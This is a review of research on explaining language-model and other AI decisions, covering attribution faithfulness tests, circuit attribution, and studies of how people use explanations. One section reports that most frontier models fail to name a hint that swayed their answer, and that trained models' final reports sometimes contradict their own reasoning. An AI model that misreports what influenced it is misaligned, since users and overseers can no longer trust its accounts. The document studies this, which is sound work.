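Deleting whole tokens produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, as deleting pixels does with pictures. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test, which keeps each word at random with a probability equal to its attribution score. If D is the distance between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the words that remain, and D₀ is the same distance when nothing remains, the result is

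max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

which is 1 if the remaining words preserve the predictions perfectly. A companion test removes words with the same probabilities and rewards a large change.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this test favours any method that gives high scores in general. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089, the best result of any established method. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

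Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. They rank the words identically, but the original test keeps 1.4 words on average for the first method and 2 for the second. With a target of one half, α is ½ for the first method and 1 for the second. The two sets of scores become identical, so the methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test with targets from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

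After the correction, random scores came last on the keeping test for both models in the study, Llama and Mistral. Grad-ELLM no longer led on that test, and on Llama the gradient and attention methods scored almost the same (0.49 to 0.51). On the removal test, Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but random scores still did better than attention on Llama and the plain gradient on Mistral.

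The methods generally did better than random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan aren't sure why. The models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order. If the second explanation is right, a display that highlights only the top few words shows the least reliable part of the ranking.

### The probability of a whole answer

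Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token for its effect on a complete response. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole response. The score compares this with its probability if token i could have been anything:

Aᵢ = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

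Computing the second probability means trying every token in the vocabulary in that position and weighting each by the probability the model assigns it, given the rest of the prompt.

Suppose the applicant's file says she is "renting" her home, and the only other word that could go there is "buying". From the rest of the file, the model gives "renting" a probability of 0.25 and "buying" 0.75. It would write the refusal with probability 0.8 if the word is "renting" and 0.4 if it is "buying". With the word unknown, the probability of a refusal is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the score for "renting" is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.

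If the file also mentions her landlord, the model might assign "renting" a probability of 99%. The probability of a refusal with the word unknown then rises to 0.796 and the score drops to 0.005, even though a buyer would still be half as likely to get a refusal. A score near zero can mean either that a word is irrelevant or that the rest of the prompt makes it predictable. A negative score means the response would have been more likely if that word were unknown.

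Shilpika and colleagues used a negative attribution score to improve an answer. They gave a small Llama model a prompt that began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model's reply contained the right year but was garbled. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" in its place. When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the reply became more coherent, and the non-word "Passentence" worked just as well. They used the score to choose what to change, but had to run the model again to find out whether the change helped.

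Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, on seven prompts. Their method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Their claims are only about the probabilities a model gives to texts, not about how it reaches its decisions.

### Sentences, seen from outside

Someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies can still delete sentences from a prompt and see how the reply changes. A version of LIME that does this needs about 1,000 queries for a typical 15-sentence prompt. Rezaee and colleagues instead use 20,000 queries to train a small network, which then scores the sentences of new prompts without querying the model. Beyond 20 prompts, this takes fewer queries in total than LIME.

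Rezaee and colleagues first train a network to recognise which parts of a prompt belong with which parts of a response, by contrasting real pairs with mismatched ones. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. The scores therefore reflect patterns in the language model's past replies, and the researchers describe them as observational rather than causal.

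To test the scores, they had models write short biographies from lists of facts and chose a sentence from each biography. The model then wrote a new biography from only the facts that a method had selected, and they measured whether the new text still implied the sentence. They repeated this with the selected facts removed. The difference between the two measurements should be large if the method found the right facts. For Llama, it was 0.11 for their method, 0.13 for LIME, 0.07 when Llama scored the facts itself, and −0.24 for random choices. For Gemma, another open model, having the model score the facts itself worked best, at 0.29, compared with 0.23 for their method.

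These differences are small because removing the right facts had little effect. With Llama, the measure was 0.62 when the model had only the facts selected by Rezaee and colleagues' method and 0.51 when it had all the others. They explain that a model can often write something plausible from memory. The measure also does not account for new text that neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, so a biography that omits a fact may still get a middling score.

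A sentence in a prompt can also affect the style of a reply rather than its content. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added, "Explain like I'm five," and the model answered with an example about a box of cookies. For one sentence of this answer, the trained network assigned 82% of the credit to the request for a simple explanation, while GPT-4o mini assigned none to the request and most to the question. Both seem reasonable, because the question determined the topic and the request probably led to the cookies. Running the prompt again without the request would show what it contributed.

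### Heads, neurons and weights

Developers may want to know which parts of a network, such as neurons or attention heads, produced an answer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. One way to find out is to run the model on two similar prompts with different answers and swap some of the internal values between the runs. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", and replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the answer to "John". If the model still answers "Mary" when most of its parts have values from the second prompt, the remaining parts were enough to produce that answer.

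Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn which parts to keep. Each part has an adjustable score s, initially zero. At each training step, the method picks a random budget k and mixes the values from the two runs. The share of a part's value that comes from the original run is

α = σ(s + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is chosen so that the shares add up to k. The method then adjusts the scores to make the original answer more likely. Because the budget keeps changing, the scores have to work at every size, and the best ten parts are always among the best twenty, like nested Russian dolls.

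The method ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers 12 combinations of model and task, with an average score of 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. The benchmark keeps different fractions of the model's parts and measures the margin between the outputs for the right and wrong answers, as a proportion of the full model's margin. The score is the area under the curve of this proportion plotted against the fraction kept. A selection that matched the full model's margin at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected parts produce a far larger margin than the full model does, which makes them good at the task but not an accurate copy of the model.

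Arora and colleagues criticise the benchmark for having no upper limit and giving most of its weight to large selections. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because the model's normal behaviour returns as the selection grows to include everything. They propose a second measure, *compactness*, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer, with more weight on small selections. On this measure their method's lead mostly disappears, and Integrated Gradients is sometimes slightly ahead.

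The method also works on weights. Given two versions of a model, it can trace a change in behaviour to a small share of the weights that differ between them.

They argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method, because the theorem covers scores that add up to the output and their method only ranks parts of the model. They also optimise directly for the question they want answered, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is a good reply if the question is which parts are enough to produce an answer, but not if it is whether a particular part was necessary. If two heads do the same job, keeping one makes the other redundant, so the second may rank low even though the model used both. The ranking also doesn't show what any part does, which is why researchers also write descriptions of neurons.

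### Asking the model what it used

The simplest way to find out what a language model relied on is to ask it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report this accurately. They gave models trivia questions along with a hint such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and asked them to end each reply with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on.

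To test whether the hint made a difference, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the hint as influential if the model had given the hinted answer with the hint but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns or had originally rejected the hint. They left out cases where the reruns split evenly.

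A model makes an *omission* error if it fails to name an influential hint and a *false attribution* if it names one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential hints. A model that always or never names the hint scores 0.50.

| Model | Names an influential hint | Names a non-influential hint | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
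| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven frontier models tested mentioned a hint less than a third of the time when it had influenced their answer. Hints rarely changed these models' answers, but when they did, the user usually had no way to know.

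The last row shows the effect of *counterfactual training*. Zhou and colleagues collected a model's own replies and rewrote only the final line of each, naming the hint if the reruns had shown it to be influential and writing "none" otherwise. They then trained the model on the corrected replies. On a smaller test set, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It was only 0.50 after training on the same lines in shuffled order, so the improvement came from the correct labels rather than from practice with the format.

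Training a model to admit the influence in its reasoning didn't work. Accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning, which users may never see, but stayed at 0.50 in the final line.

Naming the hint whenever the answer matches it does almost as well as the training. This simple rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom give the hinted wrong answer unless the hint persuaded them. But users can already see whether the answer matches their suggestion. A fairer test includes only matching answers, where the rule is no better than chance. On these, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 to 0.80, so it had learned something users couldn't see for themselves.

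The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. A model trained on hints, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers also got better at reporting claims of expertise, but it hardly improved at reporting notes in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. When two sources in a prompt disagreed and the influential one was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time. Training on user hints alone made the model worse at reporting search results.

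Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models can observe their own workings. Among replies with a draft in the model's reasoning, the final line contradicted the draft in 26%, up from 2% before training. The definition of influence has the same gap as occlusion. If a user and a search result suggest the same answer, neither may count as influential.

### Models trained to be explainable

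*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that most attribution methods are unreliable because models aren't trained to make them work. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by filling in randomly masked tokens. Because it has seen many inputs with missing tokens, the mask is a natural baseline for Integrated Gradients, whereas most language models never learned to interpret a blank token.

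They also built concepts into the network. Software labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, and a layer near the end of the network learned to detect them. The logit of any output token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts, the contributions from unnamed concepts that the model learned without labels, and a remainder. Suppose "lending" contributes 3 to the logit of "refusing", the unnamed concepts contribute 1.5 and the remainder is 0.5. The logit is then 5, and removing the "lending" contribution at that layer would lower it to exactly 2.

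The scores are calculated exactly, but the names given to the concepts may be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but a reader would misunderstand what information the model had used.

The token scores are less reliable than the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces it, but they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, which can give different numbers, as it did in the loan example. An auditor could measure the fall directly for this model by masking the token and running the model again, since its training included masked text.

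Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues say this shows similarity and not influence, because they don't test what the model would have written without those texts.

The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of this gap may be due to less training rather than to the design. In a series of smaller training runs, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the size of the run.

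### From a token score to a conclusion

Suppose an auditor finds that the applicant's postcode has the highest token score for the word "refusing". If the method was occlusion, this means that deleting the postcode made the word less likely in this reply. It doesn't show that an applicant with a different postcode would have got the loan, because the test deleted the postcode rather than replacing it with another. A low score for the postcode wouldn't clear the bank either, since the street name or the local branch could have given the model the same information.

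To find out, she can replace the postcode with other real ones, leave the rest of the file unchanged and generate the recommendation 20 times for each, because the model may give different replies to the same file. If it recommends refusal 18 times with one postcode and 6 times with another, the postcode affects the recommendation for this applicant. If nothing changes, she should vary the street and branch along with the postcode before concluding that the neighbourhood doesn't matter. She would need many more files to say anything about applicants in general.

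None of this requires access to the model's internals. Token scores can help her decide what to vary first in a long file. Zhou and colleagues similarly advise anyone with a lot at stake to rerun the model, leaving out each piece of information in turn, instead of trusting the model's own explanation. An ordinary user can do this by opening a new conversation and asking the question again without the hint.

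## How well do people judge and use explanations?

A loan officer with forty files to review is unlikely to rerun the model when he doubts a token score, as an auditor could. He reads the explanation next to the model's recommendation and decides how much weight to give it.

Researchers can ask a loan officer whether he finds the explanations clear and trustworthy, test whether he can predict the model's output for new applicants, or count how many of his lending decisions turn out well. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) treats these as separate targets. An explanation provides information, which may produce understanding, which may lead to a better result, but success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Asking people is by far the easiest of the three methods, and two studies from 2020 tested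 whether their answers predict the other two measures.

### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave simulatability tests to 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a network would classify a film review as positive, and others whether a network would classify a person in US census data as earning more than $50,000.

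In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for other cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited copy, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

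Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in any test. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). Accuracy on the edited cases rose by almost 10 points with a method that compares each case with a similar one the model has learned. With intervals this wide, the tests could easily have missed smaller benefits from the other methods.

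One failure shows how an explanation of a single output can be a poor guide to the next. The model classified a review as positive, and the explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was almost enough by itself to produce that result. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words were different. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so students could not tell from it that the output would now be negative. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

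The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. If they could recognise a useful explanation, they should have predicted better after the ones they rated highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for census data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link, though they don't rule out a weak one. A combination of four methods got some of the best ratings but improved prediction accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 percentage points.

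### From predictions to decisions

People who can predict a model do not necessarily use it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two abilities using photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI system that was correct for 75% of them. For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals the system treated as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the system had identified.

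In one experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted whether the system would classify it as above a certain percentage. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the system's recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

| | Predicting the system: photographs | Predicting the system: ingredients | Judging the meal: photographs | Judging the meal: ingredients |
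|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the system was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The results of the prediction task did not suggest that photographs would help people catch the system's mistakes. In the real task, most people preferred the version that left them more likely to accept a mistake, so their preferences were misleading. When Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments, they got the same main results.

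The researchers suspect that the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict a system's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading it. When 11 other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, 8 preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. This result fits the researchers' suspicion, but the sample is very small.

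Explanations improved people's decisions overall. People got 74% of the meals right with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% with no help. However, someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 75% right.

### Data scientists and the spike at 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model of the same kind of census data. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can see each curve on a chart.

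The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

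Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and just as willing to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready. One person who saw a rearranged chart decided that it made sense for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job to have a high income. That may be true, but the chart did not show which features the model had used.

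GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and were quicker to doubt the model when the charts were scrambled. The choice of tool therefore matters, but each tool came with a different model, so this was not a clean comparison of two explanations of one model.

### Following wrong advice

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's output when the output is wrong, or letting the system make a decision that it shouldn't. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. An explanation ought to reduce over-reliance by exposing bad reasoning, but it can also increase over-reliance by making the advice look well founded.

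*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence instead of assessing their content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent rationales led people to defer to its recommendations even when they were wrong.

Language models can make this problem worse because they write persuasively about anything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people received predictions along with explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made them follow the predictions more often, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. They took longer to decide, and their decisions were no more accurate on average.

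*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting AI advice only when checking it became easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. In another study it cites, explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers, while links to sources encouraged them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

By this standard, attribution scores are at a disadvantage. If the bank's system gives income a score of 5, the loan officer has nothing to compare the 5 with, but if it shows him the payslip it took the income from, he can see whether it misread the figure. The photographs of similar meals probably worked the same way, since anyone can tell churros with chocolate from sweet potato fries.

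When people see the system's answer may matter as much as the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to give a preliminary answer before seeing the system's.

### The evidence in 2026

Individual experiments have for years given conflicting results on whether explanations improve people's performance. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 of them, all involving tasks with a right answer, such as sorting cases into categories. People given AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, and 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, the second difference means that an average person with explanations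 would do better than about 54% of people who received only the advice.

Even that estimate may be too high, because the studies with the weakest methods reported the largest benefits. Without them, it falls to 0.07 and just misses statistical significance. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type.

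Explanations may also help when people learn the correct answer after each case, which the average would not show. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Only 10 of the studies included conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

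It makes sense that people need feedback, because someone who finds out which recommendations were wrong can learn what the explanations look like in those cases and be suspicious next time. But none of the studies varied the feedback itself, so the difference could come from something else about the experiments that provided it. Berger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and add that late or noisy feedback teaches people little. This is a problem in lending, where a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

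Explanations can also help people decide when to delegate to an AI system. In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make each prediction themselves or leave it to the system. Experts who had first received an explanation of the system's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit came from explaining how the system worked in general, so a list of scores for one applicant might not have the same effect.

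### Why a false explanation can feel right

People tend to overrate their own understanding, and this illusion of explanatory depth helps explain why ratings are such a poor guide. The applicant who reads that her income was "too low for her length of employment" may feel that she understands perfectly until someone asks how much income she would need after another year in the job. Speith and Langer point out that people who report understanding a system sometimes get such follow-up questions wrong.

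Plain writing can strengthen the illusion of understanding. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Scharrer and others in which laypeople read easy or difficult versions of scientific arguments. The easy versions were more convincing, and their readers overestimated how much they knew.

An unfaithful explanation can also score well. The applicant might rate the bank's invented reason about credit cards highly because she can compare it only with what she already believes about lending. She may give a lower rating to a letter that truthfully reports a strange reason.

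Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful explanations revealed it. A company that judged explanations by how much people trusted the model would therefore have chosen the misleading ones.

The way an attribution is presented can mislead people even when the attribution is faithful. Schuff and colleagues report that irrelevant factors, such as word length, distort how people interpret the colours in heat maps over text.

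### Experts and novices want different things

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists the Titanic's passenger records, a model that predicted who survived, and a set of SHAP charts. The novices treated the charts as the truth about the data and built their stories around them. The experts started with their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often wrote their own code instead. Several also blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model.

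Novices later averaged 81% on ten questions about the model, and experts averaged 74%. The gap could easily be chance, because there were few participants and their scores varied widely, but the experts showed no advantage. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did well because they had inspected every chart closely.

The two groups also had opposite preferences. Experts preferred dense charts and tables of counterfactuals, which let them draw their own conclusions, and some found the simple bar charts potentially biased. Novices preferred the bar charts and called the dense ones cluttered or noisy. Averaging the two groups' ratings might make all the charts look mediocre, even though each chart suited some of the participants.

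People's judgements of an explanation also depend on their goals. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, suggest that an engineer looking for a bug may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson who wants help with a decision may accept less faithfulness for a shorter explanation. Someone making a scientific discovery may want a surprising explanation, although in other settings people prefer explanations that agree with what they know. Any human scores that researchers collect to validate an automated judge will therefore depend on whom they ask and what those people are trying to do.

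### What recipients are still best placed to judge

These studies cast doubt on people's ability to tell whether an explanation is true of a model or will improve their decisions, but much less on their judgement of other things. If the applicant finds a sentence confusing, it is confusing to her, whatever its readability score. She knows whether she wanted to reapply or to complain, and so whether the letter answered her question. She also knows things that the bank's model has no input for, such as whether her employer is about to close.

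Liao and colleagues divide the criteria in a similar way. They say programs can usually measure faithfulness and stability, but they consider people's responses the best measure of whether an explanation is easy to understand, fits what the recipient knows and helps her decide what to do. Besides asking for opinions, researchers can time how long people take to understand an explanation, check whether they understood it correctly, and see whether they achieve their goal.

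Computed scores cannot readily replace people's judgments of explanations. Schuff and colleagues studied ten systems that answer questions and pick out sentences from Wikipedia as support. The usual scores measure how much those sentences overlap with the ones annotators chose. These scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations, and they became less informative as developers kept competing to raise them.

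*Actionability*, or whether people can do something useful with an explanation, is the least developed of these measures. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock-up of the system and described what they would do and what they would need to know.

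From these interviews, Mansi and colleagues compiled a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging a colleague. Others take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist, and the rest are changes of mind. When asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, one doctor could only think of trusting it more.

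The catalogue is meant to make developers write down, before testing an explanation, which action each piece of information should lead to, and then watch whether users take it. This is a much more demanding test than asking people whether an explanation seems useful. But the catalogue records only what 14 people said they would do in an imaginary situation. It also includes "trust it more" as an action, so an explanation could count as actionable just by causing over-reliance. Developers therefore also need to check whether the action was a good one.

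The bank could do this with its letter. It might expect the sentence about needing a $25,000 income to make applicants send in proof of earnings they had left out, or wait for a raise before reapplying. It could then include the sentence in its letters to a random half of refused applicants, and compare how many in each half take either step and how many eventually get a loan.

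## Can a program do the recipient's task in the recipient's place?

The bank would need many refused applicants and several months to find out whether its sentence about a $25,000 income helps anyone. A program could take a version of the test in seconds. It would read the letter and answer questions such as "Would she get the loan after another year in the job?" Its score would depend on how its answers compare with what the bank's model does, not on how it rates the letter.

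A program takes the quiz in the applicant's place. The marking is just as objective, but a letter that helps the program may not help her.

### Training an agent to use an explanation

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, built a test of this kind and called it SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. For many cases, record everything a human participant would see, including the explanation, together with the right answer.
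2. Train an agent, which is an ordinary machine-learning model, to predict the answer from the rest of the record.
3. Test the agent on new cases and note its accuracy.

The researcher repeats this for each kind of explanation, and once with no explanation. At the two-feature bank, the record for the refused applicant might contain her income and years (2 and 3), her output (8), her Shapley values (5 and 3), and the answer "yes". The agent isn't told what the scores mean and has to learn this from examples.

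To compare agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 80 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the what-if question, with 20 workers in each condition. They answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training cases | Agent, 1,000 training cases | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
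| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agent identified the one explanation that helped people. The question is about slopes, which LIME's weights approximate but SHAP values do not. People's results in the other three conditions did not differ significantly, so the order of those rows means little.

The agent's accuracy was a poor guide to people's accuracy. With LIME, the agent answered 99.7% of questions correctly, while people answered about 70% correctly. People's scores also varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many of the workers, but not all, learned how to use the weights. The agent's score shows that the explanation contains the answer, but a person still has to work out the answer from the weights.

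People with SHAP did a little worse than a coin toss. Some of them may have taken a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. The gap between SHAP and no explanation could be due to chance, but it points to a weakness in the test. The agent starts with no ideas about what a score means, while people bring their own, some of which are wrong.

LIME was the best explanation for the what-if question but helped little when the task was to detect a flaw in a dataset. Chen and colleagues reused a flaw from Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists, in which altered ages produced a spike at 38. The agent saw a set of people from one dataset, with explanations, and had to decide whether the dataset had the flaw. With 1,000 people in each set, it was right 100% of the time with SHAP or a GAM, 76% with LIME and 67% with only the model's predictions. Mechanical Turk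 workers, who saw the same information as scatter plots, were right 67% of the time with SHAP, 64% with a GAM, 48% with LIME and 41% with only the predictions.

The simulation also helped with the design of the human study. The agent's accuracy with SHAP fell to 84% when each set had ten people and to 63% when it had one. Researchers who had shown participants only a handful of cases would have concluded that SHAP doesn't help, when nobody could have found the flaw from so few.

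In a third comparison, the task was to predict a model's output on census data. LIME ranked first for the agent, as it had for Hase and Bansal's students, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent also saw an explanation of each case it had to predict, and the students did not. LIME's weights add up to roughly the model's output, so the agent may have needed to do little more than add them. With LIME, it reached 100% accuracy after 100 training cases.

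Chen and colleagues offer SimEvals for screening explanations before a human study, not for replacing one. A researcher with four candidate explanations could drop the two that do worst and test the other two on people. Chen and colleagues advise ignoring small differences between agents.

### The best that any reader could do

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from a decision instead of a question about the model. They imagine a perfect reader, who knows exactly how often each outcome follows each piece of information and always takes the action with the best expected payoff. If V is the information available, this reader's average payoff is

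R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where a is the action, s is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether an applicant would repay, and u(a, s) is the payoff. A reader with no information about the individual case has to take the same action every time, and the best such action has an average payoff of R(∅). If X stands for all the features of a case, the *theoretic value of explanation* is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

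Suppose a loan officer gains 1 when he lends to someone who repays, loses 2 when the borrower doesn't repay, and gets 0 when he refuses. If 70% of applicants would repay, lending to everyone is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 per applicant, which is better than refusing everyone. Suppose also that the files divide applicants into two equal groups, of whom 90% and 50% would repay. Lending is worth 0.7 per applicant in the first group and −0.5 in the second, so a perfect reader lends only to the first and averages 0.35 across all applicants. The theoretic value is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25.

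That calculation doesn't include an explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reader who already has the features and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from them. Explanations can help real people only because they don't use all the information in a file. The ceiling therefore depends on the decision, not the explanation, and if Δ is tiny, there is no point in testing explanations for that decision.

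We can still measure how much an explanation, Z, is worth on its own. Suppose the officer sees only a highlighted phrase, which divides applicants into two equal groups with repayment rates of 80% and 60%. Lending is worth 0.4 per applicant in the first group and −0.2 in the second, so the officer does best to lend only to the first group, and R(Z), the average over all applicants, is 0.2. The phrase provides 0.1 of the possible 0.25, and the officer would have to read the file to get the rest.

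The officer may already know much of this. Guo and colleagues collect the decisions people make without the explanation and calculate what a perfect reader could achieve from those decisions alone. If the result for this officer were 0.30, an explanation could add at most 0.05.

The ceiling limits how well a person can do, but not how much he can improve. An officer who mistook each group for the other would average a payoff of −0.25, so a good explanation could raise it by 0.60.

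Guo and colleagues used these measures to reinterpret two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were not very good at it unaided, so help could have improved their accuracy a lot. LIME heat maps raised it by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that wasn't already reflected in people's own judgements. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 points to +1, which researchers could have predicted from these measures before running the study.

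They also criticise SimEvals for measuring only what an explanation reveals by itself. A note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants reveals nothing about whether a particular applicant will repay, but it could prompt the officer to check that applicant's accounts.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the agent's accuracy at predicting the census model without any explanations rose from 82% with 16 training cases to 89% with 1,000. With enough cases, the agent, like the perfect reader, would need no explanation. The measured value of an explanation therefore depends on what its reader lacks, which may be quite different for a program than for a person.

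### Language models in place of participants

A language model needs no training for each new question, and it can read a bank's letter unedited. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the same tasks as the participants in a study by Celar and Byrne. In that study, an app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit (a familiar subject) or whether a chemical was safe (an unfamiliar one). It explained its answers either by their causes or by what would have changed them. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the app's answer in 16 new cases, and stated their confidence.

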